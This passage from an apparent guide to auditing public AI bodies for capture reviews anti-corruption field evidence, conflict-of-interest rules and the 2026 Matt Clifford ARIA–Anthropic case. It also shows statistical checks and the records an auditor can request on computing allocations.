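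Hubbard (2007), in *Putting the Power of Transparency in Context*, accepts that information mattered but disputes the popular story that newspapers alone were responsible for the change. Between the two surveys, the central government stopped including school money in a block grant that districts did not have to account for, and began paying it into separate accounts. It also abolished tuition fees for up to four children per family, so parents across the country knew that the government was supposed to be paying. Foreign donors wanted proof that grants were reaching schools before releasing aid.

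The numbers support his objection. Schools with access to newspapers improved by about 14 percentage points more than schools without, but the average improvement across all schools was about 58 points. The campaign may also have helped schools without newspapers, by an unknown amount, because district officials could not always tell which head teachers were informed. Reinikka and Svensson once attributed nearly 75 per cent of the decline in capture to the information campaign, but Svensson told Hubbard that they had become less comfortable with the assumptions behind that figure.

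Hubbard also calculated how much money officials had diverted. The share they took fell from 78 to 18 per cent, but the grant had roughly quadrupled, so the amount fell by only 12 per cent after inflation. The same thing could happen with computing time. Suppose a cluster grows from 10 million to 50 million chip-hours a year while the share going to the director's friends falls from 20 to 5 per cent. The programme could report a large improvement even though the friends' allocation had risen from 2 million to 2.5 million chip-hours.

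A replication, *Information Reduces Corruption and Improves Enrolment (But Not Schooling)*, confirms that the campaign reduced capture and that enrolment rose, but does not support the earlier claim that pupils also learned more. There is still a good case for telling people what they are owed, although the campaign was one of several causes of the improvement.

### Auditors and villagers in Indonesia

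Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran a randomised experiment on oversight in 608 Indonesian villages, each about to build a road with public money. Before work began, he told some villages that the central government's audit agency would definitely audit their project, compared with the usual chance of about 4 per cent. The auditors would read their findings aloud at an open village meeting.

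He also tried to involve ordinary villagers. In some villages his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where project leaders accounted for their spending, and in others it added anonymous comment forms. Normally only 30 to 50 of a village's roughly 2,500 adults attended, most of them from the village elite.

When the roads were finished, engineers dug samples from them to work out how much sand, rock and gravel the villages had used. The team also checked local prices and asked villagers about wages, then compared the estimated cost of each road with the cost the village had reported. On average, about 24 per cent of the spending was missing.

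The threat of an audit reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points. The invitations raised attendance by about 40 per cent and the forms produced hundreds of comments in each village, but neither had a measurable effect on missing spending overall.

Villagers did make a difference where they had a personal reason to check. The invitations reduced missing wages but had no effect on missing materials, even though materials made up about three quarters of the cost. Olken suggests that workers checked their own pay and relied on others to check the materials. The comment forms helped only when schools distributed them, because village officials could give them to their own supporters.

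The same split seems likely in a computing programme. A rejected applicant will want to see her own scores, but nobody loses enough from a badly run queue to spend a month investigating it. So an auditor has to examine the queue even if no user has complained. Who runs a user survey also matters. If a cluster's director chooses who receives it, the answers may be about as useful as comment forms from the village head.

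Audits had limits too. Almost a fifth of spending was still missing in villages that knew auditors were coming, and most of the auditors' findings were about procedure. Villages facing an audit also gave more project jobs to relatives of the people in charge. Officials who can no longer take money may find other ways to benefit, so an auditor who starts checking a panel's scores should also check renewals and emergency awards.

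### Published audits in Brazil

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by lottery, auditing how they had spent federal money, and publishing the results. About 10 to 15 auditors spent roughly ten days in each place. They checked accounts, inspected building works, and met residents to hear complaints.

Ferraz and Finan, in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), studied 373 municipalities where the mayor could stand for re-election in 2004. Among mayors with the same number of violations, they compared those audited before the election with those audited after it. The lottery decided the timing, and only voters in the first group could learn about the violations from the audit before voting.

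Publishing an audit that found two violations reduced the mayor's chance of re-election by 7 percentage points, and publishing one that found three reduced it by almost 14. Local radio strengthened the effect. In places with one station, two published violations reduced the mayor's chance by 11 points, while a clean report raised it by 17. Averaged across good and bad reports, the audits had no significant effect on elections, so looking only at the average would have missed these effects.

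Elections are only part of the reason officials behave better. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016) found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8 per cent and made later legal action 20 per cent more likely. In its model, most of the reduction came from fear of costs other than losing an election. But elections still matter. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan) found that mayors who could stand again misappropriated 27 per cent less than mayors who couldn't.

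The Brazilian result may not hold in other countries. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (2019) combined coordinated trials and found no evidence overall that typical non-partisan campaigns change how people vote. The trials took place in six developing countries, according to William & Mary, whose researchers took part. EGAP's *Strengthening Local Political Accountability Through Information in Uganda* suggests some reasons campaigns fail. Information released just before an election leaves politicians no time to improve and rivals no time to come forward. Information also does little where the seat is safe, or where people don't trust the organisation that supplies it.

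A civil society group that wants to watch a public AI body should therefore decide who will use its findings before it collects them. A table of allocations is useful to an applicant who can appeal, or to a legislator about to vote on the budget. It will probably change little if it reaches only people who already suspect wrongdoing. Hubbard reports that when Uganda's government published figures on a related grant for school buildings, publication worked only in communities "literate and assertive enough to act". In very poor communities, officials could buy off the people who might complain.

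### Secrecy and ARIA

None of these studies involved a public AI body, but they suggest conditions to look for in one. Secrecy comes first, because Ugandan officials could easily take the school grants while schools did not know about them.

British law shields the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) from some public scrutiny. ARIA funds high-risk research, including work on AI, and is one of Clifford's models for the AIRR programme directors. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 created the agency without adding it to the list of public bodies in the Freedom of Information Act 2000, so the public has no right under the 2000 Act to see, for example, ARIA's correspondence with a company it funds. The 2022 Act also exempted ARIA from the public procurement rules then in force. Ministers argued that a small agency needed to move quickly and that answering information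 requests would slow it down.

ARIA must still produce annual accounts, which the head of the National Audit Office examines, and anyone can still ask its sponsoring department for papers the department holds. These accounts and papers may show how much ARIA spent and on what, but they are less likely to show why ARIA chose one proposal over another. An auditor would particularly want to know this about an agency whose chair's private interests have already caused a dispute.

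Evaluation bodies have better reasons for secrecy. A published test question soon becomes useless, and a detailed report on how to misuse a model could help someone do it. But a body can keep its questions private and still publish which models it tested, when it finished, and whether the developer asked for changes to the report. Outsiders can easily see when a body stops publishing reports, as the US centre did, but they can't infer the motive from that alone.

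### Expertise, suppliers and discretion

Publishing a test report does little good if nobody outside the industry can check it. The field evidence for this is indirect. Bardhan and Mookherjee's model predicts more capture when one side is much better informed, but it concerns villagers deciding how to vote, which is very different from scientists repeating a test. An auditor can still ask whether anyone independent of developers has tried to reproduce the body's results, and what happened when they did.

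The argument for worrying about a dominant supplier relies mainly on theory and individual cases. Ferraz and Finan describe one in Caculé, a Brazilian municipality that was building a sports complex. The tender required bidders to have at least R$100,000 in capital and a particular quality certificate. Only one company qualified, and investigators found that it had paid kickbacks to the mayor. The invented panel's criterion of "industry-standard tools" worked similarly. But such a requirement can be sensible if the cluster's users have written all their programs for one chipmaker's software, so the auditor needs to find out whether users wanted it.

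Uganda offers some evidence of the risk in discretionary funds. Schools there received far more of their grants after the government replaced the block grant with separate payments, although too many other things changed in those years to credit the new payments alone. In Britain, Sovereign AI has more discretion over the start-ups' share of computing time than the open competition allows. An official can direct computing time to friends as easily as cash, though it is harder to steal.

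### Who pays the watchdogs

The evidence about paying watchdogs comes from a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there hired and paid their own pollution auditors, and an audit often cost less than taking the readings. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this for about half of 473 factories (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Each of these factories had to accept a randomly chosen auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians rechecked a sample of the readings. In the second year, accurate auditors also earned more.

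Under the old system, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed a factory to be within the legal limit. The reform reduced these false readings by 80 per cent, and factories in the treatment group cut their pollution. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from hiring better people. Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. A government that copied only the central fund might see less improvement.

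The closest parallel in AI is a developer that chooses and pays the company that tests its model. Public evaluation bodies don't usually depend on such fees, but the charities and research groups that might check their work also need money. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 newsletter article, traces some of this funding. Redwood Research, which studies methods for making AI safe, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. SaferAI, which rates developers on safety, gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment round in the developer Anthropic. SaferAI has nonetheless lowered Anthropic's score three times.

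The article contradicts itself about how one large funder spent $336 million, so an auditor should use it as a lead and check the tax filings. Even if every figure is right, the article does not show that money changed a rating. Redwood's fall in revenue may only mean that a grant cycle ended. But a group with one or two funders could lose most of its budget after a single decision, and its staff know this when they choose what to investigate. Groups can also depend on developers for access. METR, a testing organisation with more varied funding, can examine unreleased models only because developers allow it, according to the article.

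### Official auditors in the United States

The Indonesian and Brazilian results both depended on government auditors who could visit and demand financial records. In the US federal government, inspectors general do much of this work. They audit and investigate their own agencies, including the Commerce Department, which is responsible for the US centre, and NSF, which is responsible for NAIRR.

In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful, but did not reinstate the inspectors who had sued, partly because the president could have given the notice and dismissed them again. Several of the offices also lost staff that year as the government encouraged federal employees to resign.

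Career auditors keep working after an inspector is dismissed, so these dismissals don't prove that any AI programme lacks oversight. They do make it riskier for an inspector to publish something the president would dislike. For a particular programme, it is easy enough to check whether the inspector's post is filled, how many auditors the office employs compared with 2024, and when it last published an audit of the programme. If it has never published one, the other two answers matter less.

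### Where the press and civil society are restricted

Uganda restricted opposition parties during the newspaper campaign, so disclosure can work without open political competition. But the campaign exposed district officials, whom the central government wanted to control. Hubbard stresses that the government began the disclosure after seeing the first survey's results. Newspapers would have found disclosure harder if ministers had been taking the money.

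China's state chip fund is a closer case to AI computing. The fund, formally the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, has invested public money in chip companies since 2014. In the summer of 2022, the Communist Party's discipline commission announced that it was investigating the fund's head and several people connected with its management. The state evidently had some internal oversight, but outsiders had no independent audit to help them judge whether the commission had found all the misconduct or had chosen its targets for political reasons.

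In such a country, a lack of complaints means little because rejected applicants may be afraid to complain. An auditor or foreign partner would do better to interview users in private and count what they received, as the survey team did in Ugandan schools.

### Checklist

The conditions below show where to look more closely. The last column rates the evidence that each condition matters, and most of that evidence comes from outside AI.

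| Condition | Observable sign | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The body does not publish its awards, or refuses to release scores and reasons | Fairly good, from Ugandan schools, though other reforms happened at the same time |
| Users who don't know what they are owed | Eligible researchers cannot say how much time is available or how to appeal | Fairly good, from the same schools |
| No active official auditor | The post is vacant, staff numbers are falling, or the office has never audited the programme | Strong, from an experiment in Indonesia and a lottery in Brazil |
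| Watchdogs that depend on developers | A developer chooses or pays the tester, or one funder with a stake in a developer provides most of the budget | Strong for pollution audits in Gujarat; indirect for AI |
| Few outside experts | Nobody independent of developers has tried to reproduce the body's results | Indirect, mostly from theory |
| Discretionary funds | Officials make awards outside open competition and record no reasons | Suggestive, from Uganda's change to separate payments |
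| One dominant supplier | A tender attracts one bidder, or contains a requirement that only one company meets | Weak, from theory and individual cases |
| Nobody able to act on findings | Critical reports or successful complaints have never changed a decision | Moderate, from Uganda and Brazil, with mixed results elsewhere |

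## Checking officials' past jobs, shareholdings and next jobs

Weak oversight makes capture easier, but someone still needs a reason to divert the resource. To find out who might have one, an auditor records what each person on the control map has earned from developers, owns in them or hopes to get from them. The auditor then compares these interests with the decisions each person made. The work is mostly clerical, and it tends to go wrong when the auditor leaves someone out or relies on a single register.

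### Who goes on the list

The list covers everyone at a control point, including people who prepare a decision without signing it. For a computing programme, this means the panel, the staff who screen applications, anyone who can override a ranking, advisers, and employees on loan from companies. Unpaid people belong on it too. Matt Clifford, who wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, took no salary when he became the Prime Minister's AI adviser in January 2025. But he reported directly to the Prime Minister and was to bring together a team from Downing Street and DSIT, the minister Feryal Clark told Parliament in a written answer, *Matt Clifford* (2025).

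For each person, the auditor records:

- past employers, with dates and any money they still owe the person;
- shares and options, both vested and unvested;
- outside pay, such as consulting fees and directorships;
- funders, if a company or foundation pays for the person's post, laboratory or charity;
- later jobs, with the date on which talks began;
- the same interests for a spouse and other close family.

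Companies that pay staff in shares usually hand them over in stages. A share has vested once the employee can leave and still keep it. Suppose Northway, the invented developer, grants an engineer 10,000 shares over four years and she leaves for a public post after three. She keeps 7,500 and would normally lose the rest. If Northway lets the other 2,500 vest while she is in office, it is still paying her. Some private companies also hold back shares until the company lists on a stock exchange or someone buys it. An official with such a grant may own no shares today and still gain a large sum if the company lists next year.

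### Comparing registers

Public bodies publish different information about the same person. In February 2025, DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025) listed 40 direct investments, one of which he had already sold. It also listed four holdings through a partnership and six private funds. Some of the companies, including the San Francisco Compute Company and Hadean Supercomputing, had an obvious connection to public computing.

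Clifford also chaired ARIA, the research funding agency exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026) lists his directorships and public posts but none of these investments, because the agency's policy is to collect personal shareholdings but not publish them. It also withholds expired interests and the interests of connected people, so a board member's past employers may not appear either.

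The register, dated 9 January 2026, still listed Clifford as the Prime Minister's adviser. The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic* reports that he had stepped down in 2025, although DSIT had said his term ran until 12 January 2026. The discrepancy is probably harmless, but it shows why an auditor should ask for a person's actual start and end dates.

Comparing registers can also reveal links between officials. Clifford, who sat on AISI's advisory board, had money in Plural Platform and shares in Phasecraft. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) shows that Hogarth, who then chaired AISI, was a general partner at Plural and chaired Phasecraft. Both men had declared these interests, and such overlaps are common among technology investors. An auditor would want to know whether either man ever had to judge the other's work.

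The chair is rarely the only board member with ties to AI companies. ARIA's register shows that one board member, Nick McKeown, advises AI21, which builds language models. Another, Max Jaderberg, is president of Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company in the same corporate group as Google DeepMind.

Some declarations omit the details needed to check for conflicts of interest. When Suzanne Ashman became managing partner of Sovereign AI, the unit published *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026). The notice describes a five-stage competition with more than 60 candidates, in which ministers took no part. It also states that she is recused from decisions that may conflict with her interests, and that she agreed the details with the Permanent Secretary, the department's most senior civil servant. That passage names no company, so an outsider cannot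 check whether she withdrew when she should have. The auditor has to ask the department for the agreement.

### Shares that are hard to price or sell

An official with shares in a listed company can look up their value and sell them the same day. Most AI start-ups and some of the largest developers are unlisted, so the best guide to the value of their shares may be the price in the last funding round, which could be a year old. Investors in these rounds tend to buy preferred shares, whose extra rights make them worth more than the ordinary shares that employees hold. The company may also have to approve any buyer, so an official who wants to sell may have to wait until it organises a sale.

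In an invented example, an official owns 2,000 shares in Northway and declares them at their last price of £40 each, or £80,000 in total. Northway is about to raise money at £150 a share, which would make her shares worth £300,000. If investors are waiting for her institute's report on Northway's new model, a favourable report could be worth £220,000 to her, almost three times the value she declared.

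DSIT dealt with this problem by fixing the sale price of Hogarth's shares. He held shares in four companies that fell directly within the scope of his work at AISI: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold his shares in the first three, and in the AI company Faculty, at their value in June 2023, when he became chair, so he gained nothing from any later rise. He arranged to receive no personal financial gain from his stake in Stability AI.

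When an official sells shares at a frozen price, any gain above that price goes to the buyer. If the official in the example sells at £40 when the shares are worth £150, the buyer makes £220,000. That is acceptable if the buyer is a stranger, but less so if the buyer is her business partner. DSIT's page on Hogarth does not name the buyers, so an auditor should ask who they were.

The 15 conditions Clifford accepted as adviser show how awkward the details become. He had to use "reasonable endeavours" to sell his shares in Faculty, at no more than their value when he signed. That value could come from the latest valuation. If there had been none for 12 months, Faculty and Clifford would determine the price and discuss it with DSIT, which would give Clifford a part in setting his own price cap. If he couldn't sell the shares within six months, he and DSIT would decide what to do next. He had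 sold them all by February 2025.

Clifford could keep his other AI investments but could not add to them or change their size without written permission. He also had to withdraw from his own firm's investment decisions and from all public procurement decisions. A freeze like this stops an official from trading on inside information, but he can still gain when a company he partly owns does well, so the freeze works only if he also recuses himself.

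### How an American waiver works

The main US rule is a criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, which bars executive branch employees from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that affects their own financial interests. The ban also covers matters that affect the interests of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner or any organisation the employee works for or helps to run. A prospective employer's interests count as soon as negotiations begin.

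A particular matter focuses on specific people or companies, or on a small and identifiable class of them. A contract to test Northway's model would qualify, and so, probably, would a rule for the handful of companies that build the largest models. A broad plan for the national economy would not, so an official who owns shares in an AI developer could legally help write one.

Officials with a conflict can recuse themselves or sell, and those the government asks to sell can often defer the capital gains tax. They can also request a waiver:

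1. The official discloses the interest in full to the person responsible for the appointment, before taking any part in the matter.
2. That person considers the size of the interest, its share of the official's wealth, the importance of the official's role and how sensitive the matter is.
3. If the interest is "not so substantial as to be deemed likely to affect the integrity" of the official's work, he or she signs a written waiver.
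4. The agency consults the Office of Government Ethics where practicable, and must release the waiver to anyone who requests it.

Members of federal advisory committees can get a waiver more easily, because the appointing official only has to certify that the government's need for their services outweighs the potential conflict of interest.

A regulation exempts small holdings of publicly traded shares. The limit has long been $15,000 when a matter involves specific companies. An official with $15,000 of Microsoft shares can therefore work on a Microsoft contract without a waiver, but an official with $5,000 of shares in an unlisted developer needs one to work on that developer's contract.

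In March 2025 the White House counsel granted a waiver to David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks and his firm had already sold more than $200 million of investments related to cryptocurrency, of which at least $85 million was his own. The waiver covered the remaining cryptocurrency investments, and a later waiver covered AI investments.

The waiver system is weak because the person who signs the waiver often wants the official to start work. Comparing an interest with the official's total wealth also favours the rich, since a $1 million stake is 1 per cent of a $100 million fortune. A waiver makes it legal for the official to take part in a decision but leaves the interest in place. The auditor should examine decisions made under a waiver as closely as any others, and check that each one falls within the waiver's dates and subject.

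The statute does not cover many of the people who run public AI programmes. The San Diego Supercomputer Center, which leads the new operations centre for NAIRR, belongs to a university, and its staff are not federal employees. NSF generally requires the institutions it funds to have their own conflict-of-interest policies, so the auditor should request the university's policy and its records.

### Matching interests to decisions

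The auditor next puts each person's interests and decisions on one timeline. The invented case of the former Northway engineer who now chairs an allocation panel shows why the order of events matters.

| Month | Her interests | Her decisions |
|---|---|---|
| January | Joins the panel; declares 2,000 Northway shares | None |
| March | No change | Helps to write the scoring criteria |
| May | Begins talks with Northway about a job | Chooses reviewers for the next round |
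| July | Talks continue | Leaves the room for a vote on Northway's partner |
| September | Announces the job | Resigns |

Before she recused herself in July, she had influenced the result through the criteria and the reviewers, whom she picked while negotiating with Northway. An auditor who checked only the votes would have found no problem, because the minutes would show a proper recusal.

To test an official's recusal, the auditor needs to know whether the official received the papers or discussed the matter with colleagues beforehand, and who made the decision in her place. If an assistant whose promotion depends on her made it, the recusal did not achieve much. Emails, calendars and the circulation lists for board papers usually show this better than the minutes do.

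It also helps to count how many decisions involved an official's declared interests and how many of those the official withdrew from. If the minutes record withdrawals from 9 of 12 such decisions, the other three may be breaches or poor minute-taking, and the auditor should look at them first. The count also shows whether recusal is workable. A chair who withdraws from 4 of 40 board items a year can still do the job, but one who has to withdraw from 22 cannot.

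### Matt Clifford and ARIA

Clifford had been ARIA's chair since 2022. He was the Prime Minister's representative to the 2023 AI Safety Summit, led the review behind the Action Plan from July to September 2024, and became the Prime Minister's adviser in January 2025. On 2 September 2026, he announced that he was joining Anthropic as managing director of international affairs, where he would lead the company's work with governments outside North America as part of a policy team of 70. He intended to stay on as chair of ARIA.

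Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the minister for AI. In the committee's letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" and asked four questions. Chris McDonald, the minister responsible for ARIA, replied on 18 September. McDonald (2026) described the safeguards in detail but did not directly answer her last question.

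| What Onwurah asked | What McDonald replied |
|---|---|
| How had the government protected confidence in ARIA's independence? | Clifford would recuse himself from decisions that could be considered to benefit Anthropic. Further conditions now applied until he left. |
| What assessment came before the decision to let him stay? | Officials had considered whether they could sufficiently mitigate actual and perceived conflicts, in line with the code of conduct for public board members. |
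| What would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic? | Clifford must not use what he learned as chair to its advantage, and ARIA must not share sensitive information inappropriately. |
| Could a conflict ever be too serious for recusal, and require a change of role? | No direct answer. Officials would reconsider the safeguards if circumstances changed, and would review how the department handles conflicts. |

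Clifford had already resigned by then. He decided on 6 September and announced it the next day. According to Jones (2026), in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, he wanted to keep the new job from becoming "a distraction from Aria's incredible work". The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. In *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, Stan (2026) thinks the same facts could support either version.

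The government asked Clifford to stay on as chair until 6 November while it looked for a successor, and he agreed. McDonald set five conditions for this period. Clifford must withdraw from decisions about the wider AI sector that could benefit Anthropic disproportionately, and he must prevent ARIA's information from helping the company. ARIA may not agree any partnership with Anthropic. Clifford may not use his position as chair to support Anthropic's fundraising or public profile, and he must report any public position Anthropic takes that could conflict with his duties. ARIA must tell the department every two weeks how it has used these measures.

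#### The case for letting him stay

Clifford and his new employer had some reasonable arguments. He had told officials about the job by 31 July, more than a month before the public knew. Officials assessed the conflict and agreed safeguards with the department's interim Permanent Secretary in August. *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports Anthropic's position that working with governments would not conflict with his role at ARIA. Anthropic also told the press that he would recuse himself from any ARIA business related to the company. His ARIA post was non-executive, and bodies like ARIA would struggle to find a knowledgeable chair with no outside interests.

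But the governments outside North America include Britain's, which funds ARIA. Clifford would have been paid to influence ministers on one company's behalf while chairing an agency that those ministers sponsor. Recusal from decisions about Anthropic would not cover decisions about its competitors, its suppliers or research that could make its products more valuable. The conditions for the transition do cover the wider AI sector, which is a large part of what ARIA funds, but they leave Clifford to judge, at least at first, whether a benefit to Anthropic is disproportionate.

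#### What an auditor could conclude

The facts establish a serious conflict of interest but do not meet the tests for capture, because neither committee identified a decision by ARIA that departed from its purpose in Anthropic's favour. Clifford's later job is also weak evidence about the Action Plan, because he had finished reviewing it two years earlier and its recommendations to expand public computing would have helped many companies.

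An auditor would also need the date Clifford and Anthropic began to talk, since McDonald gave only the date officials found out. The auditor would then look at what ARIA decided between the two dates, when nobody in government could have enforced a recusal, and in August, when officials were still working out the safeguards. The auditor could also ask whether Clifford's pay includes Anthropic shares, which McDonald's letter does not mention. For the earlier period, the auditor could check the memorandum of understanding that the government signed with Anthropic in February 2025, a month after Clifford became adviser, though he may have had nothing to do with it.

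Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, asked for some of the missing papers. The committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) contains six questions for the business secretary, including what criteria officials had used and whether the government would publish their assessment. McDonald's letter to Onwurah describes the assessment but does not include it. The fortnightly reports may be more useful, since they should show how often Clifford actually withdrew.

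Two earlier moves to Anthropic offer a comparison. Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister, became an adviser to the company, and Liam Booth-Smith, his chief of staff in Downing Street, took a job in external affairs there. A government committee published advice on both. In *Advice letter Liam Booth-Smith External Affairs Anthropic PBC*, the committee was reassured that more than eleven months had passed since he left office and that the government had changed. In *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, it noted a gap of 14 months but accepted that it was hard to show that everything he had learned as prime minister was out of date. Clifford had no gap at ARIA. If 14 months left some doubt about a former prime minister, it is hard to see how officials could have been comfortable with a chair who was still receiving board papers.

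### Whether future jobs change decisions

An official who hopes to join a developer might make lenient decisions to please it. She could also try to show her skill, which might make her stricter, since a company that wants secure models has good reason to hire the tester who broke into its last one. Officials who want to please should favour likely employers in particular, while those who want to show skill should do tougher or more accurate work whichever company it concerns. Researchers have found both patterns.

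US patent examiners often leave for law firms that file patent applications. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann compared examiners' decisions on applications from the firms that later hired them with their decisions on other applications. Examiners granted roughly 13 to 18 per cent more patents to their later employers. They have little say over which applications they receive, so they could not simply have picked those firms' strongest ones. They were also more lenient toward other firms they could plausibly have joined. Later inventors cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests that the examiners had approved weaker applications.

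Credit rating analysts sometimes move to companies they have rated. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia compared such analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Before changing jobs, the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings relative to those of the other agencies. The researchers found no sign that the analysts had inflated other companies' ratings, so general optimism is an unlikely explanation.

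*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues, 2015) traced the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. The lawyers had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. The study measured toughness by the damages collected as a share of investors' losses, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. Lawyers who later left for private firms that defend such cases were, if anything, tougher than those who stayed, except in Washington, where the study found some evidence of lenience among departing lawyers.

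Other work on finance suggests that employers reward skill. Elisabeth Kempf (2020), in *The Job Rating Game*, found that investment banks were more likely to hire the more accurate analysts at the rating agency Moody's. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) found that more American bank regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, the opposite of what one would expect if banks hired them as a reward for lenient enforcement.

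These results conflict less than they seem to. The patent and credit rating studies tested whether officials treated their future employer better than other companies. The SEC study tested whether officials who left were softer overall than those who stayed. A lawyer could be tougher than her colleagues in general and still go easy on one firm. An auditor should therefore compare how the same official treated a later employer and its rivals, because comparing leavers with stayers could miss a favour to one firm.

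None of these studies involved people who test AI models. Testers are perhaps most like rating analysts, since both judge companies that might hire them, and there are few such companies. But developers also badly need people who can find faults in models, so testers may also have a strong wish to show that skill. It would be reasonable to suspect favouritism toward a specific employer without assuming that everyone who plans to leave is lenient.

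Employers may also want an official's contacts. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen (2012) found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost about 24 per cent of their lobbying revenue when the senator left office, even though their expertise had not changed. A developer could therefore gain from hiring an official whose past decisions were all fair. In that case, the auditor should look at how the official's former colleagues treat the company after the move.

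### Why statistics rarely settle it in a small institute

The patent study worked because examiners make an enormous number of decisions, whereas an evaluation body may publish only 20 reports in two years. Suppose that employees who later joined the developer being evaluated led 5 of the 20 reports, and that 4 of those 5 were favourable. Other employees led the remaining 15, of which 6 were favourable. The rates are 80 per cent and 40 per cent, a difference that could make headlines even though the first rate is based on only five reports.

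Fisher's exact test shows how easily chance could produce it. The institute issued 10 favourable reports and 10 unfavourable ones. If future jobs made no difference, the 5 reports by later hires would be like 5 drawn at random from the 20, and there are 15,504 ways to draw them. In 2,100 of these draws, exactly 4 reports are favourable, and in 252 all 5 are:

p = (2,100 + 252) / 15,504 ≈ 0.15

Chance alone would therefore produce a result at least this suspicious about 15 times in 100, a probability of 0.15. This one-sided figure counts only gaps that make the later hires look lenient. Counting equally large gaps in either direction doubles it to 0.30. Researchers usually want a probability below 0.05 before they treat a difference as more than chance. To meet that threshold, all 5 of the later hires' reports would have had to be favourable, which gives a one-sided probability of about 0.016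 if the total number of favourable reports stays at 10.

The test is equally weak evidence that officials are unbiased. If later hires wrote favourable reports 80 per cent of the time and others 40 per cent, an institute with this many reports would get a one-sided p-value below 0.05 only about a quarter of the time. A director could therefore truthfully announce that "no statistically significant bias was found" even if the institute had a serious problem. With twice as many reports and the same rates, 8 of 10 against 12 of 30, the p-value falls to about 0.03.

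Even that would not prove favouritism. One person may have led several of the reports, in which case the reports are not independent evidence. The institute may have assigned staff to the models they admired or knew best, or one developer's models may have been safer. Someone who will join a developer next year is also still counted among the "others" today. And an auditor who compares ten developers has about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one p-value below 0.05 by luck, if the comparisons are independent.

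With only five reports, it makes more sense to read them. The auditor can remove the names of the staff and developers from the test results, ask two outside experts to judge them, and compare the experts' wording with that of the published reports. If both experts call a result "serious" that is described in the report as "limited", and an earlier draft shows that the staff member who was later hired changed the word, that is far better evidence than the percentages. If the experts agree with all five reports, the 80 per cent rate probably means that the models did well.

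## Checking who receives public computing time

An allocation panel may decide hundreds of applications a year, so statistics are more useful for auditing a computing programme than for auditing a small testing institute. Getting the records is usually the hard part, because programmes tend to announce the winners and publish little about unsuccessful applicants.

### Records to request

The auditor should ask for a data file that uses one application number to follow each project from its first form to its last job on the machine. The file should cover:

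- applications, including those that staff ruled ineligible or applicants withdrew;
- scores from each reviewer, with names, dates and later changes;
- awards, with the hours requested, the hours granted and the type of chip;
- hours used, month by month;
- queue priority, and who set or changed it;
- overrides, with the reason and the person who approved each one;
- renewals and top-ups, which may never have gone to the panel.

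Without the rejected applications, nobody can tell whether Northway's partners won unusually often or just applied unusually often. If a programme reviews applications in stages, the auditor needs the records of each stage. In India, for example, larger requests for subsidised chips get an additional review, according to the newspaper Business Standard.

The scheduler, the software that decides which job runs next, should log hours used and queue priority. It normally records who submitted each job, how many chips the job needed, how long it waited and how long it ran. Suppose 64-chip jobs from Northway's partners wait three hours on average, while other people's wait nineteen. Somebody may have changed a priority setting, and the auditor can ask who did it.

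The file should also include small awards, because they often go through a quicker process. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* describes a Rapid Access route that offers small and medium-sized British organisations up to 20,000 GPU-hours each. EuroHPC JU (2026) promises results within two weeks of each monthly cut-off for its benchmark and development access. Applicants need this speed, but fifty awards of 20,000 GPU-hours would total one million GPU-hours.

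Before looking at any results, the auditor should write down which applicants count as linked, to avoid later choosing whichever definition gives the widest gap. The definition might cover anyone who, in the past three years, has worked for, taken money from or published with a panel member's former employer.

### What the programmes publish

In its first call, the NAIRR Pilot promised to post the lead researcher, institution, title and abstract of every project it supported. Outsiders can use this list to count projects by university, but the pilot did not promise to post each project's computing hours. Hours sometimes appear in publicity. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* mentions that work by David Baker, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, received 5,000 hours on a Texas system called Lonestar.

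The pilot's early recipients included Brown, Harvard and Stanford, but also less famous institutions such as the University of Memphis, according to Inside Higher Ed. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that the pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states in its first two and a half years, but still asks whether national computing programmes will reach researchers at institutions with fewer resources. The number of states doesn't answer this, because a state with one small project counts as much as California.

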